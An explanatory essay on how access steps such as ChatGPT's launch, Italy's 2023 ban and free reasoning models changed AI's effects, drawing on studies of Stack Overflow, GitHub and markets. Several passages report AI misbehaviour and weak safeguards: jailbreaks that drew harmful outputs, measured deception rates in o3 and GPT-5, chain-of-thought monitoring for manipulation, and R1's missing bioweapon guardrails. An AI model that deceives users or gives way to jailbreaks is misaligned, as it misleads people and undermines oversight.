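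Dialogue mattered more, because the older models needed carefully written prompts. Ye and colleagues found that deleting the word "Answer" from the end of the original GPT-3's prompt sharply reduced the share of usable replies on most of the datasets they tried, and sometimes the model gave no answer. The instruction-following models had already improved on this. ChatGPT went further by letting people correct a poor first attempt in the next message. Schulman told Heaven that it inferred what people meant more readily, and that users could get what they wanted "by going back and forth".

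OpenAI's own rules were also partly responsible for the delay between the model and its release to the public as a chatbot. For a long time, they forbade developers from building most open-ended chatbots. Altman left this out when he recalled that OpenAI had kept urging developers to build products around dialogue and that nobody quite did. When OpenAI launched a general chatbot itself, it did something it had not allowed most of its customers to do.

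It is hard to say which of these changes contributed most to ChatGPT's spread. Leike said that the team didn't understand what was driving it. Accounts of the private tests also conflict. Brockman remembered a weak response, while Schulman and Fedus remembered testers who liked the chatbot. If Brockman is right, a free chat window was not enough by itself, and people probably also needed to see examples from other users. On the first day, people had ChatGPT debug code, write a *Seinfeld* script and produce a cookie recipe, and in the days after the launch Schulman saw his Twitter feed fill up with screenshots. Each screenshot showed other people something to try, which solved the testers' problem of not knowing what to ask in a way that a small private test can't.

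### Was the dialogue training a capability step after all?

Leike qualified his remark about capability by saying that, in another sense, OpenAI had made the model more aligned with what people want to do with it, which he called "amazing progress". Fedus said the conversational data had turned out to have a big positive effect. On this view, describing ChatGPT as an old model with a new interface leaves out the most important research behind it.

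That research was *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People read pairs of responses and mark the one they prefer. In the version OpenAI had used for InstructGPT, a second model then learns to give each response a score r that predicts these choices:

P(people prefer response a to response b) = σ(r(a) − r(b))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses, so the predicted chance rises from one half towards 1 as a's score rises further above b's. Further training makes the chatbot produce high-scoring responses more often. For ChatGPT, the preferences covered behaviour specific to conversation, such as asking a follow-up question when a request is unclear, admitting to being an AI and refusing certain tasks. The stock phrase "As a language model trained by OpenAI" emerged because raters ranked it highly, without anyone having written it into the rules.

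The benchmark results give this objection little support if capability means the most a skilled person can get out of a model. Ye and colleagues concluded that this kind of training made responses more human-like but did not directly improve performance, and worsened it on some tasks. In their tests, the older code-davinci-002, which lacked this training, often scored highest when the prompt included examples. OpenAI calls such losses the *alignment tax*.

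Most people, however, aren't skilled at writing prompts and never got the best results GPT-3.5 could produce. The dialogue training improved the results they got, perhaps by a great deal. Most of that training therefore counts as part of the access step, as it did with InstructGPT.

The human feedback training that made ChatGPT easier to direct was still a technical advance. Such a method can also work on a stronger model, and OpenAI used human feedback again for GPT-4. ChatGPT's access step therefore included some alignment work that OpenAI could reuse, whereas the company would have learned nothing about training its next model from only dropping a fee.

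### From a million users to more than a billion

More than a million people tried ChatGPT in its first five days. A Korean news report, 문 (2026), *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, lists later milestones, and the table adds figures from other reports. Nearly all of these figures come from OpenAI. The exception is the one for January 2023, which analysts at the bank UBS estimated from web traffic.

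| Date | Users | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 1 million in total | Company count |
| January 2023 | 100 million a month | Outside estimate |
| November 2023 | 100 million a week | Company count |
| August 2024 | 200 million a week | Company count |
| July 2025 | Over 700 million a week | Company count |
| October 2025 | 800 million a week | Company count |
| February 2026 | 900 million a week | Company count |
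| July 2026 | Over 1 billion | Company count |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion a week | Company count |

The two entries of 100 million can both be correct. A monthly count includes everyone counted in any week within that month, so it is always at least as large as the weekly count.

The company's own counts can include the same person more than once. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points to a footnote in a September 2025 study by OpenAI researchers. OpenAI identified logged-in users by their accounts and other visitors by cookies, the small files that websites store in a browser. Someone with two accounts can count twice, and so can someone who visits from a phone and a laptop without logging in. It is unclear when OpenAI began including visitors without accounts in its public totals, so the early and late rows may not measure the same thing. Nobody outside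 the company has a good estimate of how many separate people the 1.2 billion represents, but even a generous allowance for double counting leaves hundreds of millions.

The Express Tribune's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that OpenAI had aimed for ChatGPT to reach a billion users in early 2026 but missed the target as competition increased. Some of the missing users were presumably using rival chatbots, so ChatGPT's figures increasingly understate the access step for AI as a whole.

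Weekly user counts combine people who use different models. According to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, OpenAI said around the start of December 2026 that over 100 million of its more than 1.2 billion weekly users were paying, or about one in twelve. The rest use whatever the free version offers.

### Effects on questions, papers, schools and law

ChatGPT's launch is an unusually good natural experiment on whether institutions react to what AI can do or to how many people use it. If they react to capability, the reaction should have begun in early 2022, when GPT-3.5 models became available to programmers, rather than after the launch that November.

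Five days after ChatGPT's release, the moderators of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, temporarily banned answers written with it. Too many were wrong but looked plausible on a quick reading. Anyone could now produce such answers in seconds, faster than volunteers could check them.

Its users then began to post less. In *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (2024), Maria del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs compared Stack Overflow with forums that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were programming forums in Russian and Chinese, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and the others dealt with mathematics, at which it was poor. The calculation is a *difference in differences*:

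effect = (Stack Overflow after − Stack Overflow before) − (other forums after − other forums before)

Subtracting the second bracket removes any change that all the forums shared, such as a general decline in posting. After that subtraction, posting fell by about 25% within six months of the launch. Newcomers and experienced users both posted less, and readers' votes showed no significant change in the quality of posts, so ChatGPT had not displaced only trivial questions.

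This is the best evidence that access itself changed behaviour. Programmers were the one group who could easily have used GPT-3.5 before November, and GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on an OpenAI model, had been on general sale since June, but the fall began when the free chatbot was released. GPT-4 reached subscribers late in the six months and may have added to the fall. Some Russian and Chinese programmers surely got around the restrictions, though, so the true effect would be larger than the estimate.

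In science, the traces took longer to appear. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Dmitry Kobak, Rita González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) adapted the method epidemiologists use to estimate excess deaths, which compares actual deaths with the number expected from earlier years. Using over 15 million abstracts, they projected each word's frequency in 2024 from its frequency in 2021 and 2022, then looked for words that appeared far more often than projected. "Delves" was one of the most conspicuous. The excess implied that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of the biomedical abstracts of 2024.

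That figure is a lower bound because it misses abstracts that a model polished without leaving any of the telltale words. It is weaker evidence about the launch itself than the Stack Overflow result, because by 2024 scientists could choose among several chatbots, many of them much stronger than the first ChatGPT. The abstracts therefore reflect the combined effect of capability and access steps.

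ChatGPT reached schools in the middle of the school year. Los Angeles blocked it on school systems in December 2022, and New York City, the largest school district in the United States, followed in January 2023, citing harm to learning and doubts about the accuracy of its answers. The New York block covered only the schools' devices and networks, so pupils could still use ChatGPT on their phones. In May the city's schools chancellor, David Banks, lifted the block, wrote that the first reaction had overlooked what the technology could do for pupils and teachers, and promised teachers resources for using it. This was an example of societal adaptation, because the district changed its policy even though ChatGPT was no less able to write an essay than it had been in January.

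ChatGPT's influence on lawmaking is easier to exaggerate. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, such as hiring or policing, so a chatbot that could be used for nearly anything fitted badly. But European governments had been discussing rules for general-purpose AI since late 2021, and the position they adopted on 6 December 2022 already contained some. ChatGPT had been released only six days earlier, so those rules can't have been a response to it.

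Parliament's version of June 2023 went much further. It placed duties directly on the makers of *foundation models*, the large models on which others build products, and required disclosure when a machine had generated content. The final law, from 2024, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, with additional duties for those that pose a "systemic risk". It presumes such a risk when a developer has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model. An access step helped put these models at the centre of the debate, and legislators answered with a threshold based on training computation, a stand-in for capability. By that measure the original ChatGPT would probably have escaped the strictest rules. (Italy's data protection authority used older privacy law against ChatGPT itself in March 2023.)

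### Why OpenAI saw little risk, and what it learned

OpenAI's staff judged ChatGPT's safety by comparing it with models already in use. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy, told Heaven that GPT-3.5 was already in use and that the company knew it was "already safe enough". ChatGPT produced unwanted responses in testing, but only of kinds that GPT-3.5 also produced. ChatGPT had also learned to refuse many requests. Staff and outside groups tried to break it, trusted users gave feedback, and limited evaluations suggested that it was a bit more factual and safer than other models. The team worried most that it made things up, but other models on the market did too.

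The weakness in this argument is arithmetic. The number of bad outcomes depends on three things:

harm = users × requests per user × share of requests that end badly

The comparison with GPT-3.5 concerned only the last of these. To use invented numbers, if training halved the share of bad outcomes while the number of users rose from 100,000 to 10 million, each conversation would be safer, but total harm would still rise fiftyfold. OpenAI's staff didn't expect so many users, which partly excuses the mistake. Altman said he would have expected about a tenth of the attention.

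This sum leaves out some effects. Testing for toxic or false responses would not have flagged a good essay on *Macbeth*, because it is not an unwanted output. Such essays cause trouble for a school only when many students can get one the night before the deadline.

After the launch, OpenAI's team collected the worst ChatGPT outputs it could find, some from viral posts and some from people who wrote in privately. They included songs praising abusive priests and code for stealing credit card numbers. Many came from *jailbreaks*, prompts that trick a model into doing something its developer has trained it to refuse. OpenAI added these examples to its training and testing data. It also used one chatbot to attack another and trained the target on the attacks that worked, a method called *adversarial training*.

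The people who built the model already knew about most of these problems. Agarwal said that they had known about its biases, and Leike said that they had known about jailbreaking. Public use made these problems urgent and produced many more examples of them. The clearest surprise was how much people probed ChatGPT's political views and cared about them. Schulman had underestimated this, and thought that better choices in collecting training data might have reduced the problem. Two years of serving API customers had not shown OpenAI how strong this interest would be, because a company that buys a model to summarise complaints, for example, has little reason to ask about its political views.

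When OpenAI announced GPT-4 in March 2023, it said it had spent six months aligning the model using lessons from ChatGPT and from an adversarial testing programme. ChatGPT had been public for only three and a half months by then, so its users could have influenced only the later part of that work. Their attempts to trick GPT-3.5 remained useful as evidence of how people try to trick chatbots, but couldn't show what a malicious user might do with abilities that GPT-3.5 lacked.

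### The race that followed

Investors reacted faster than schools. In January 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI's partner since 2016, announced a new investment of up to $10 billion. Share sales under way at the time reportedly valued OpenAI at $29 billion. Documents that Kahn saw projected a loss of about $545 million for 2022, but also a rise in revenue to $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024, with ChatGPT attracting customers. Most of the spending went on computing and data, which the next capability step would also need.

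Google reportedly declared an internal "code red". Its first response was also an access step. It announced the chatbot Bard in February 2023 and opened it to users in March. Bard ran on a version of LaMDA, a conversational model that Google had first shown in 2021 and kept mostly out of public reach. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI staff, had also trained a similar assistant before ChatGPT appeared and had used it for research. It released its chatbot Claude in March. More than one company had a capable chatbot in 2022, and ChatGPT's reception made holding one back a competitive disadvantage.

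In February, Microsoft put a chatbot running on an early version of GPT-4 into its search engine, Bing. Unlike ChatGPT, this release introduced a stronger model and a mass product at the same time. Agarwal pointed out that the search setting also raised the standard for accuracy, because users may forgive a playful chatbot for inventing a fact but expect a search engine to be right.

OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before it released ChatGPT, so ChatGPT did not cause GPT-4. ChatGPT influenced capability later, by attracting investment, though it is impossible to say how much of that money would have arrived anyway. Microsoft had already put $3 billion into OpenAI before the new deal. But investors came to expect far more of OpenAI. According to Radar Digital, a funding round in November 2026 valued the company at $1.25 trillion, about 43 times its January 2023 valuation.

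In October 2022 Altman proposed to OpenAI's board that the company soon release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before Stability AI or someone else did. In the email, which became public in a lawsuit and which Willison reproduces, he argued that this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it harder for new efforts to get funding. ChatGPT, launched two months later, had the opposite effect, as investors around the world rushed into language models. By the summer of 2026, 문 reports, competition from Google and Anthropic had slowed ChatGPT's growth, and Anthropic had at one point overtaken OpenAI in value.

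## Italy's ban on ChatGPT: access withdrawn while the model stayed the same

For four weeks in the spring of 2023, people in Italy officially lost access to ChatGPT while people in France, Austria and Spain kept it. The model stayed the same. OpenAI had released GPT-4 to subscribers in all four countries two weeks before the ban, so a capability step could not explain why Italians might have begun to behave differently from their neighbours in April. ChatGPT's launch had not allowed such a clean comparison, because most of the world got the chatbot on the same day.

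### The order and the changes that ended it

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversations and some subscribers' payment details, as AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported. Ten days later the president of Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, used emergency powers to order OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The order was based on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, and the authority saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train the model. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024) lists two further grounds for the order: ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people, and it had no age check, although OpenAI intended the service for users over 13.

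The authority restricted the use of data rather than banning ChatGPT itself. The order took effect as soon as OpenAI received it, and the company responded by blocking users in Italy, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

The complaint about training data applied equally to the GPT-3 models that OpenAI had been selling to programmers since 2020. The authority acted only after a widely used product had leaked its users' conversations.

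On 11 April the authority offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April. IAPP's *Garante permits reactivation of ChatGPT in Italy* reported that OpenAI had by then made its privacy policy easier to find and created a form that let EU citizens opt out of having their personal data used for training. The form could not remove data from models OpenAI had already trained. OpenAI had also added an age check to keep out children under 13. These changes were a case of societal adaptation, and they reached beyond Italy because the form was open to people across the EU.

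The authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, partly for failing to run an information campaign it had ordered in April 2023. Rome's civil court annulled that decision on 18 March 2026 because the case had passed to the Irish regulator once OpenAI had a recognised base in Ireland (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). The court did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

### Comparing Italy with its neighbours

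The first full week of Italy's ban ran up to Easter, when many people work less, so simply comparing Italy before and during the ban would be misleading. The studies therefore use difference in differences, the method behind the Stack Overflow result, but compare countries instead of forums. In an invented example, the share of programmers who publish code on a given day falls from 30% to 27% in Italy and from 28% to 27% in France, which had no ban. The estimated effect of the ban is Italy's three-point fall minus France's one-point fall, or a fall of two percentage points.

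With daily records for thousands of people, researchers can fit the same idea as an equation:

y(i, t) = a(i) + b(t) + β · D(i, t) + error

Here y(i, t) is the output of person i on day t. a(i) is that person's usual output, which reflects lasting differences in skill or habit, and b(t) is the effect of whatever influenced everyone that day, such as the approach of Easter. D is 1 for people in Italy during the ban and 0 otherwise, so β is the effect of the ban.

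This comparison assumes that, without the ban, outcomes in Italy would have changed in parallel with those in the other countries. Researchers can't observe that directly, but they can check whether outcomes moved together in the weeks before the ban. They can also run the same calculation on a date when nothing happened, which should give an effect near zero.

### Programmers gave three different answers

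GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, records the time of every public action, which makes it a natural place to look for the ban's effects. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported a first result within three weeks of the ban. A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced it with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). Bonabi, Bana and colleagues then followed more people for longer in *Beyond Code* (2025).

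| Study | GitHub users | Compared with | Part of the ban covered | All users studied | Less experienced users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, first paper | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | Five working days up to 11 April | No significant change in total activity | Not the main comparison |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, later paper | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | First four working days | No significant change in output | Output up about 8% |
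| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | All four weeks | Output down 6.4% | Output down 15.2% |

The first paper became known for a temporary fall in *releases*, finished versions of a program that others can install. Among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, the chance of publishing one fell by about half for two working days and then recovered. On a typical day only about 2.4% of these users published a release, and the sample had only about 960 of them in Italy, so the estimate amounts to roughly 12 fewer people a day. Broader measures of their activity showed no significant change, and neither did releases by users who listed no organisation. Kreitmeir and Raschky state that their later paper supersedes this one, so the 50% fall should no longer be quoted as their finding.

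The later paper measured whether each person had done any productive work on GitHub on a given day. Experienced users, whose accounts dated from before 2017, carried on much as before, except that they closed slightly fewer *issues* (entries in a project's list of bugs and requests). Newer users became more active when they lost ChatGPT, though the evidence for this is fairly weak on the main measure of output. The evidence on quality is stronger. Project owners accepted more of the newer users' proposed changes, and that result held after a correction for testing many outcomes at once.

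Kreitmeir and Raschky suspect that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they could not recognise. They cite an analysis of 517 programming questions in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers were wrong and users missed the errors 39% of the time. They concede that the chatbot may simply have been a distraction.

Bonabi and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They counted new projects, saved code changes and proposals to change other people's projects from eight weeks before the four-week ban to four weeks after it. They matched Italians with similar users abroad. Output fell during the ban and then returned to its earlier level, as expected if access was the cause. The newest quarter of users accounted for most of the loss, while the others showed no significant change.

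Differences in study length can't be the main reason the two studies disagree about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues offer this explanation because a few days may be too short to see effects on work that runs in cycles of weeks, but they already estimate a 7.9% fall in the first week alone, compared with the week before. Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall change over nearly the same days.

The measures also differ. A programmer who saves one change instead of ten still counts as active in one study but as far less productive in the other. Kreitmeir and Raschky got broadly similar results when they used counts, though, so the disagreement may instead come from the choice of people. Their "less experienced" group includes anyone who joined GitHub from 2017 on, about half the sample, and some of those people had been there for six years. The comparison countries and the matching differ too.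 Nobody has rerun one study with the other's definitions, so it is still unclear whether losing ChatGPT helped or hurt beginners.

The longer study also has results that are hard to explain. Output fell most in the first and fourth weeks and barely fell in the third. The fourth week included 25 April, a public holiday in Italy and Portugal but not in France. Bonabi and colleagues adjust for the number of working days, but not for people who also took off the Monday before the holiday. They also report that Italians reviewed and discussed code 9.6% more after the ban than before it, and attribute the increase to the return of ChatGPT. But Italians had access in both periods, so access alone can't explain the increase.

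### A 9% fall in share prices

Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, looked at what investors thought the ban would cost. They paired 228 listed Italian firms with 228 in the rest of the EU and Britain that had similar size and profitability and were in the same industry. Firms in information and in professional, scientific and technical services counted as highly exposed, because ChatGPT could help with many of the tasks their staff perform. The calculation takes one more difference than the GitHub studies:

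effect = (exposed Italian firms − other Italian firms) − (exposed firms elsewhere − other firms elsewhere)

Over the four weeks, exposed Italian firms had a shortfall of 8.7%, more than half of which came from the second bracket. Exposed firms elsewhere beat other firms by 4.7%, which implies that exposed Italian firms trailed other Italian firms by only about 4%. Small and young firms did worse than large and old ones, and the Italian market as a whole showed no significant reaction. Bertomeu and colleagues ran a similar test on a date in August 2022 when Moody's, a credit rating agency, lowered its outlook for Italy. Exposed firms did not underperform then, so they were not just more sensitive to bad news about the country.

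Still, 9% is far too much to reflect only a month without a chatbot. If a firm is worth 15 times its yearly profit, a month's entire profit is about 0.6% of its value. Either investors expected longer-lasting harm, such as years of stricter regulation, or the estimate picked up unrelated news. Bertomeu and colleagues found no notable rebound in the two months after ChatGPT came back and suggest that the ban may have damaged confidence in these firms' long-run prospects. If so, the share prices reflect fear of Italian regulators more than the value of access in April 2023.

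Their evidence on financial analysts is closer to actual use. They compared analysts based in Italy with analysts abroad who covered the same Italian firm, so that news about the firm would affect both groups. The Italian group's chance of issuing at least one forecast in a month fell by 10.9% relative to the foreign group's. In the published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, they also ran software that detects machine-written text on analysts' work, and the results indicated that analysts in Italy had used less AI during the ban.

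### How much access Italy really lost

Many Italians immediately looked for a way around the block. The usual tool is a *virtual private network* (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. In their first paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted mix of other EU countries. On the first working day of the ban, Google's 0-to-100 index of searches about VPNs was 52 points higher in Italy than this comparison predicted. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals its users' locations, rose by about 9% over the week. They concluded that the brief fall in releases probably reflected time spent finding a way back to ChatGPT. If so, their first result measured the disruption caused by the block rather than how useful ChatGPT was.

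Bonabi and colleagues tried to rule out this problem by repeating their analysis on the first week alone, because they assumed few people would have had a VPN by then. But the search data suggest that people were setting up VPNs that week. Employers often forbid VPNs on office machines, so the block probably held better at work than at home.

People seem to have got around blocks in other countries too. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China or Russia, among other countries. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, searched scientific preprints for words that ChatGPT uses unusually often and estimated that its use was 7.7% higher in restricted countries than in others. Scientists in restricted countries may have needed more help with English, which could explain the difference without the restrictions having increased use, but the restrictions clearly didn't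 prevent it.

Italians also had alternatives, including GitHub Copilot, which kept working throughout the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude were still accessible, but according to Bonabi and colleagues, Bard didn't launch in Europe until July 2023, and Claude didn't until May 2024. Bonabi and colleagues go too far in concluding that no general chatbot was available, since they don't consider the one Microsoft had added to Bing in February.

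Workarounds shrink the measured effect, and so does the fact that many people had never used ChatGPT:

average effect = share who used ChatGPT × share of those who really lost it × effect on each of them

Suppose that 30% of Italian programmers on GitHub had been using ChatGPT and that a third of them got around the block. Both figures are guesses. Only 20% of the programmers would then have lost access, and an average fall of 6.4% across the whole group would mean that those 20% produced about 32% less. That is a large effect for a chatbot four months old. Even Copilot, which was built for programming, raised completed tasks by about 26% in a field experiment that Bonabi and colleagues cite. Either ChatGPT had already spread very widely among these programmers, or the 6.4% is too high.

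The ban was also short, and OpenAI was negotiating publicly to end it, so a programmer could put off an awkward task until May. Losing a tool for a month is not the reverse of gaining it permanently, particularly for institutions, which change how they work more slowly than individuals do. A school that had stopped setting essays as homework because of ChatGPT had little reason to bring them back for one month.

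## Reasoning models: the same ability moves from paying users to everyone

A *reasoning model* works through a problem at length before it answers. Over about a year, companies gave this new ability to larger and larger groups. OpenAI sold the first prominent reasoning model to subscribers in September 2024, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek gave away a model that closely matched it. In August 2025, OpenAI began switching reasoning on for people who had never asked for it.

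### o1 and the people who paid for it

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to write a long *chain of thought* before answering. In this text, the model splits a problem into steps, corrects errors and changes approach. Its accuracy on competition mathematics rose with more of this training and with more computing per answer. OpenAI's charts put computing on a logarithmic scale, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the computing again.

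| Test (one attempt per problem, except Codeforces) | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a contest for strong American school pupils | 9% | 45% | 74% |
| Codeforces programming contests, percentile among human competitors | 11 | 62 | 89 |
| GPQA Diamond, expert science questions | 51% | 73% | 77% |
| MMLU, exam questions on 57 subjects | 88% | 92% | 91% |

When OpenAI took the commonest answer from 64 attempts at each AIME problem, o1 reached 83%.

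This was a large capability step for people with hard mathematics or code to do, but a much smaller one for others. The MMLU score hardly moved, and human raters who compared o1-preview with GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, did not prefer o1-preview for some language tasks. Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability* described o1 as well ahead of every other language model on the market and reported that it was surprisingly hard to write puzzles o1 couldn't solve.

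The model with the best scores was not yet available outside OpenAI. In September, OpenAI released o1-preview to subscribers, who were at first limited to 30 messages a week, and to selected API customers. In December it released the full o1, along with a new $200-a-month subscription, but people on the free plan got neither model.

The cost of reasoning helps explain the limits. A developer pays for most of an ordinary chatbot's capability once, during training. A reasoning model also needs extra computing for every answer, because it may write pages of working to produce one line, so it is more expensive to give away than the first ChatGPT was.

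OpenAI also hid the model's raw chain of thought and showed subscribers a summary. It did this partly for competitive reasons and partly because it wanted to monitor the raw text for signs of manipulation, which it thought would work only if it had not trained the chain of thought to please users.

### DeepSeek gives it away

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. It barely advanced the frontier, scoring 79.8% on AIME against 79.2% for the then-current version of o1, and 71.5% on GPQA Diamond against o1's 75.7%.

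R1 widened access in several ways. The app was free, and anyone could download the weights under a licence that allowed commercial use. Users could read the whole chain of thought. Programmers paid $2.19 per million *tokens* (fragments of words) of output, compared with $60 for o1. The research group Epoch AI (*Open-weight models*) described R1 as rivalling o1 at a thirtieth of the cost. Few people could run the full model themselves, because its 671 billion parameters required a server with several expensive chips. But other companies could host it, and DeepSeek also published smaller models trained on R1's output, some of which ran on a laptop.

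By 27 January the app topped Apple's American chart of free apps. That day Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost about 17% of its market value, or nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. On 30 January Italy's Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Taiwan and Australia barred the app from government devices, and South Korea suspended new downloads from mid-February until late April. The release of o1 had prompted no comparable reaction, although o1 was the larger capability step.

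OpenAI put a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, into the free version of ChatGPT on 31 January. It had announced the model in December, before DeepSeek released R1, but Altman promised free access only on 23 January, three days after R1's release. R1 may therefore have prompted the model's free release, though not its development. A week after the launch, OpenAI began showing users more of the model's reasoning. In August it published two open-weight reasoning models, which OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe as meant for teams that want to run models on their own infrastructure.

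### Access or news?

The timing of Nvidia's fall suggests that news about Chinese engineering was not the only cause. DeepSeek had published the model underneath R1 in December, with a figure of about $5.6 million for its training, and R1's scores came out on 20 January. Nvidia's shares still ended that week higher than before the release. They fell sharply on the next trading day, after a weekend in which DeepSeek's app climbed the charts.

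Wider access to AI is no reason to sell a chip maker's shares, since more users need more chips. Investors sold because they inferred that companies could build strong models with far less hardware, and that American export controls had not stopped a Chinese firm from doing it. The most plausible account is that people paid attention when they did because of the free app, and were then alarmed by the news about costs and China. Investors may also just have needed a week to digest a technical paper. No study separates these explanations as clearly as the Stack Overflow comparison did for ChatGPT.

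The $5.6 million covered only the final training run, at an assumed rental price for chips, and left out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of hardware. By July 2025 Nvidia had become the first company worth $4 trillion.

The government bans were more clearly about access. Officials worried about an app that sent users' data to China, and they would have had the same worry about a much weaker chatbot. Their orders did not restrict the weights, so a company could still run R1 on its own servers in a country whose ministries had banned the app.

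*Are We Ready for a ‘DeepSeek for Bioweapons’?* (Adler, 2025) used the four months between the o1 preview and R1 to measure how quickly a new ability spreads. Steven Adler, who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, acknowledged that the true lag may have been longer, because OpenAI reportedly had something like o1 for months before announcing it. He thought R1 did little specific harm because it spread general reasoning and nothing outright dangerous.

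The safeguards didn't spread with the reasoning ability. OpenAI found that a model which reasons about its safety rules resists jailbreaks better. On one test, StrongREJECT, o1-preview scored 0.84 and GPT-4o scored 0.22. Adler reports that Anthropic tested R1 itself and called it the most concerning model it had examined, because it had few if any guardrails against questions about bioweapons. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and it also found that R1 was not yet very capable in that field. Still, anyone who downloads the weights can remove the developer's protections.

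### GPT-5 makes the choice for the user

After January 2025, people could use a reasoning model for free in either company's chatbot. In ChatGPT almost none of them did. Willison (2025) quotes the figures Altman gave in August, days after the launch of GPT-5:

| Share of ChatGPT users who used a reasoning model on a given day | Before GPT-5 | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Under 1% | 7% |
| Plus ($20 a month) | 7% | 24% |

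The Plus figure is more surprising because these users had already paid, yet on a typical day 93% of them did not use the better model. GPT-4o was the default, and ChatGPT's menu listed names such as o3 and o4-mini with little guidance for newcomers on which to pick.

GPT-5 removed the need for users to choose a model. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for hard ones, and a *router*, a program that chooses between them. The choice depends on the type and difficulty of the conversation, whether it calls for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trains the router on signals that include when users switch models by hand. Free users also got the router, but with lower usage limits, and a smaller model took over once they reached those limits.

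In absolute numbers, the increase was much larger among free users. Suppose 200 million free users and 10 million Plus users opened ChatGPT on an average day (invented figures). The number of people using reasoning models each day would have risen from under 2 million to 14 million on the free plan, and from 0.7 million to 2.4 million on Plus.

How much people gained from GPT-5 depended on which model they had been using. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, puts the November 2024 version of GPT-4o at 129, o3 at 147 and GPT-5 at 150. A subscriber who already used o3 gained about 3 points, well within the margin of error, while someone who went from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with reasoning gained up to 21. The GPT-5 score is for the model using a lot of reasoning, so most free users gained less than that, but not so much less that the difference between the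 two groups disappears.

That may be part of why subscribers were so unimpressed, though many were also upset at losing GPT-4o. Fast Company's *You're using ChatGPT all wrong* (2025) contrasts the heavily promoted launch with the muted and often angry response. It reports that Altman published the usage figures while explaining why paying users faced tighter limits. The figures therefore come from a company justifying a shortage of computing, and they cover only the first days, when people were trying out something new. They also count users and don't measure how much each person used it.

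OpenAI could learn how reasoning models fail without this mass audience. Before the launch, it tested o3 and GPT-5 on conversations representative of real ChatGPT use and found deception in 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of GPT-5's reasoning responses. But it needed the wider audience to learn when ordinary people want reasoning, because o3's users had deliberately chosen that model.

OpenAI then partly reversed the access step. According to its *ChatGPT release notes* for 11 December 2025, it removed automatic switching for users of the free plan and of Go, a cheap subscription. They would get the fast model by default and could still choose "Thinking" from a menu. OpenAI said it wanted to "maximize choice", but few people had used the choice before, so computing costs are a likelier motive. Speed may be another. In January 2026 OpenAI cut its reasoning models' thinking time, writing that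 users preferred faster responses. In March 2026 free users still had to select "Thinking" to get reasoning, and then got a small model, GPT-5.4 mini.

Between January 2025 and March 2026, free users always had access to some reasoning model, but the default changed.

### Measuring the unused ability

Six weeks after removing automatic reasoning from the free plan, OpenAI published *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), in which it regretted that people made too little use of such abilities. The report defines the capability overhang as the gap between what the tools can do and what a typical user does with them. Its main measure is the number of *reasoning tokens*, which make up the text a model generates while working towards an answer.

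Among Plus subscribers, the report compares a "power user" at the 95th percentile with the median user. The power user consumed seven times as many reasoning tokens overall and almost three times as many per message. Since

reasoning per user = messages × reasoning per message

the rest of the gap implies that power users also sent somewhat more than twice as many messages. OpenAI's own employees used 15 times as much reasoning as the typical subscriber. That comparison sets an average against a median, though, and a few very heavy users can pull up an average without affecting a median.

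The measure doesn't match the definition, because it compares users with one another rather than with what the model can do. If everybody used ChatGPT only for recipes, the ratio would be close to one even though the overhang would be very large. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that its proxy doesn't capture the limit of what the tools can do. More tokens also don't always mean better use. OpenAI had reported that GPT-5 outperformed o3 with 50% to 80% fewer output tokens, and when the company shortens its models' thinking time, measured "depth" falls even if users haven't changed anything.

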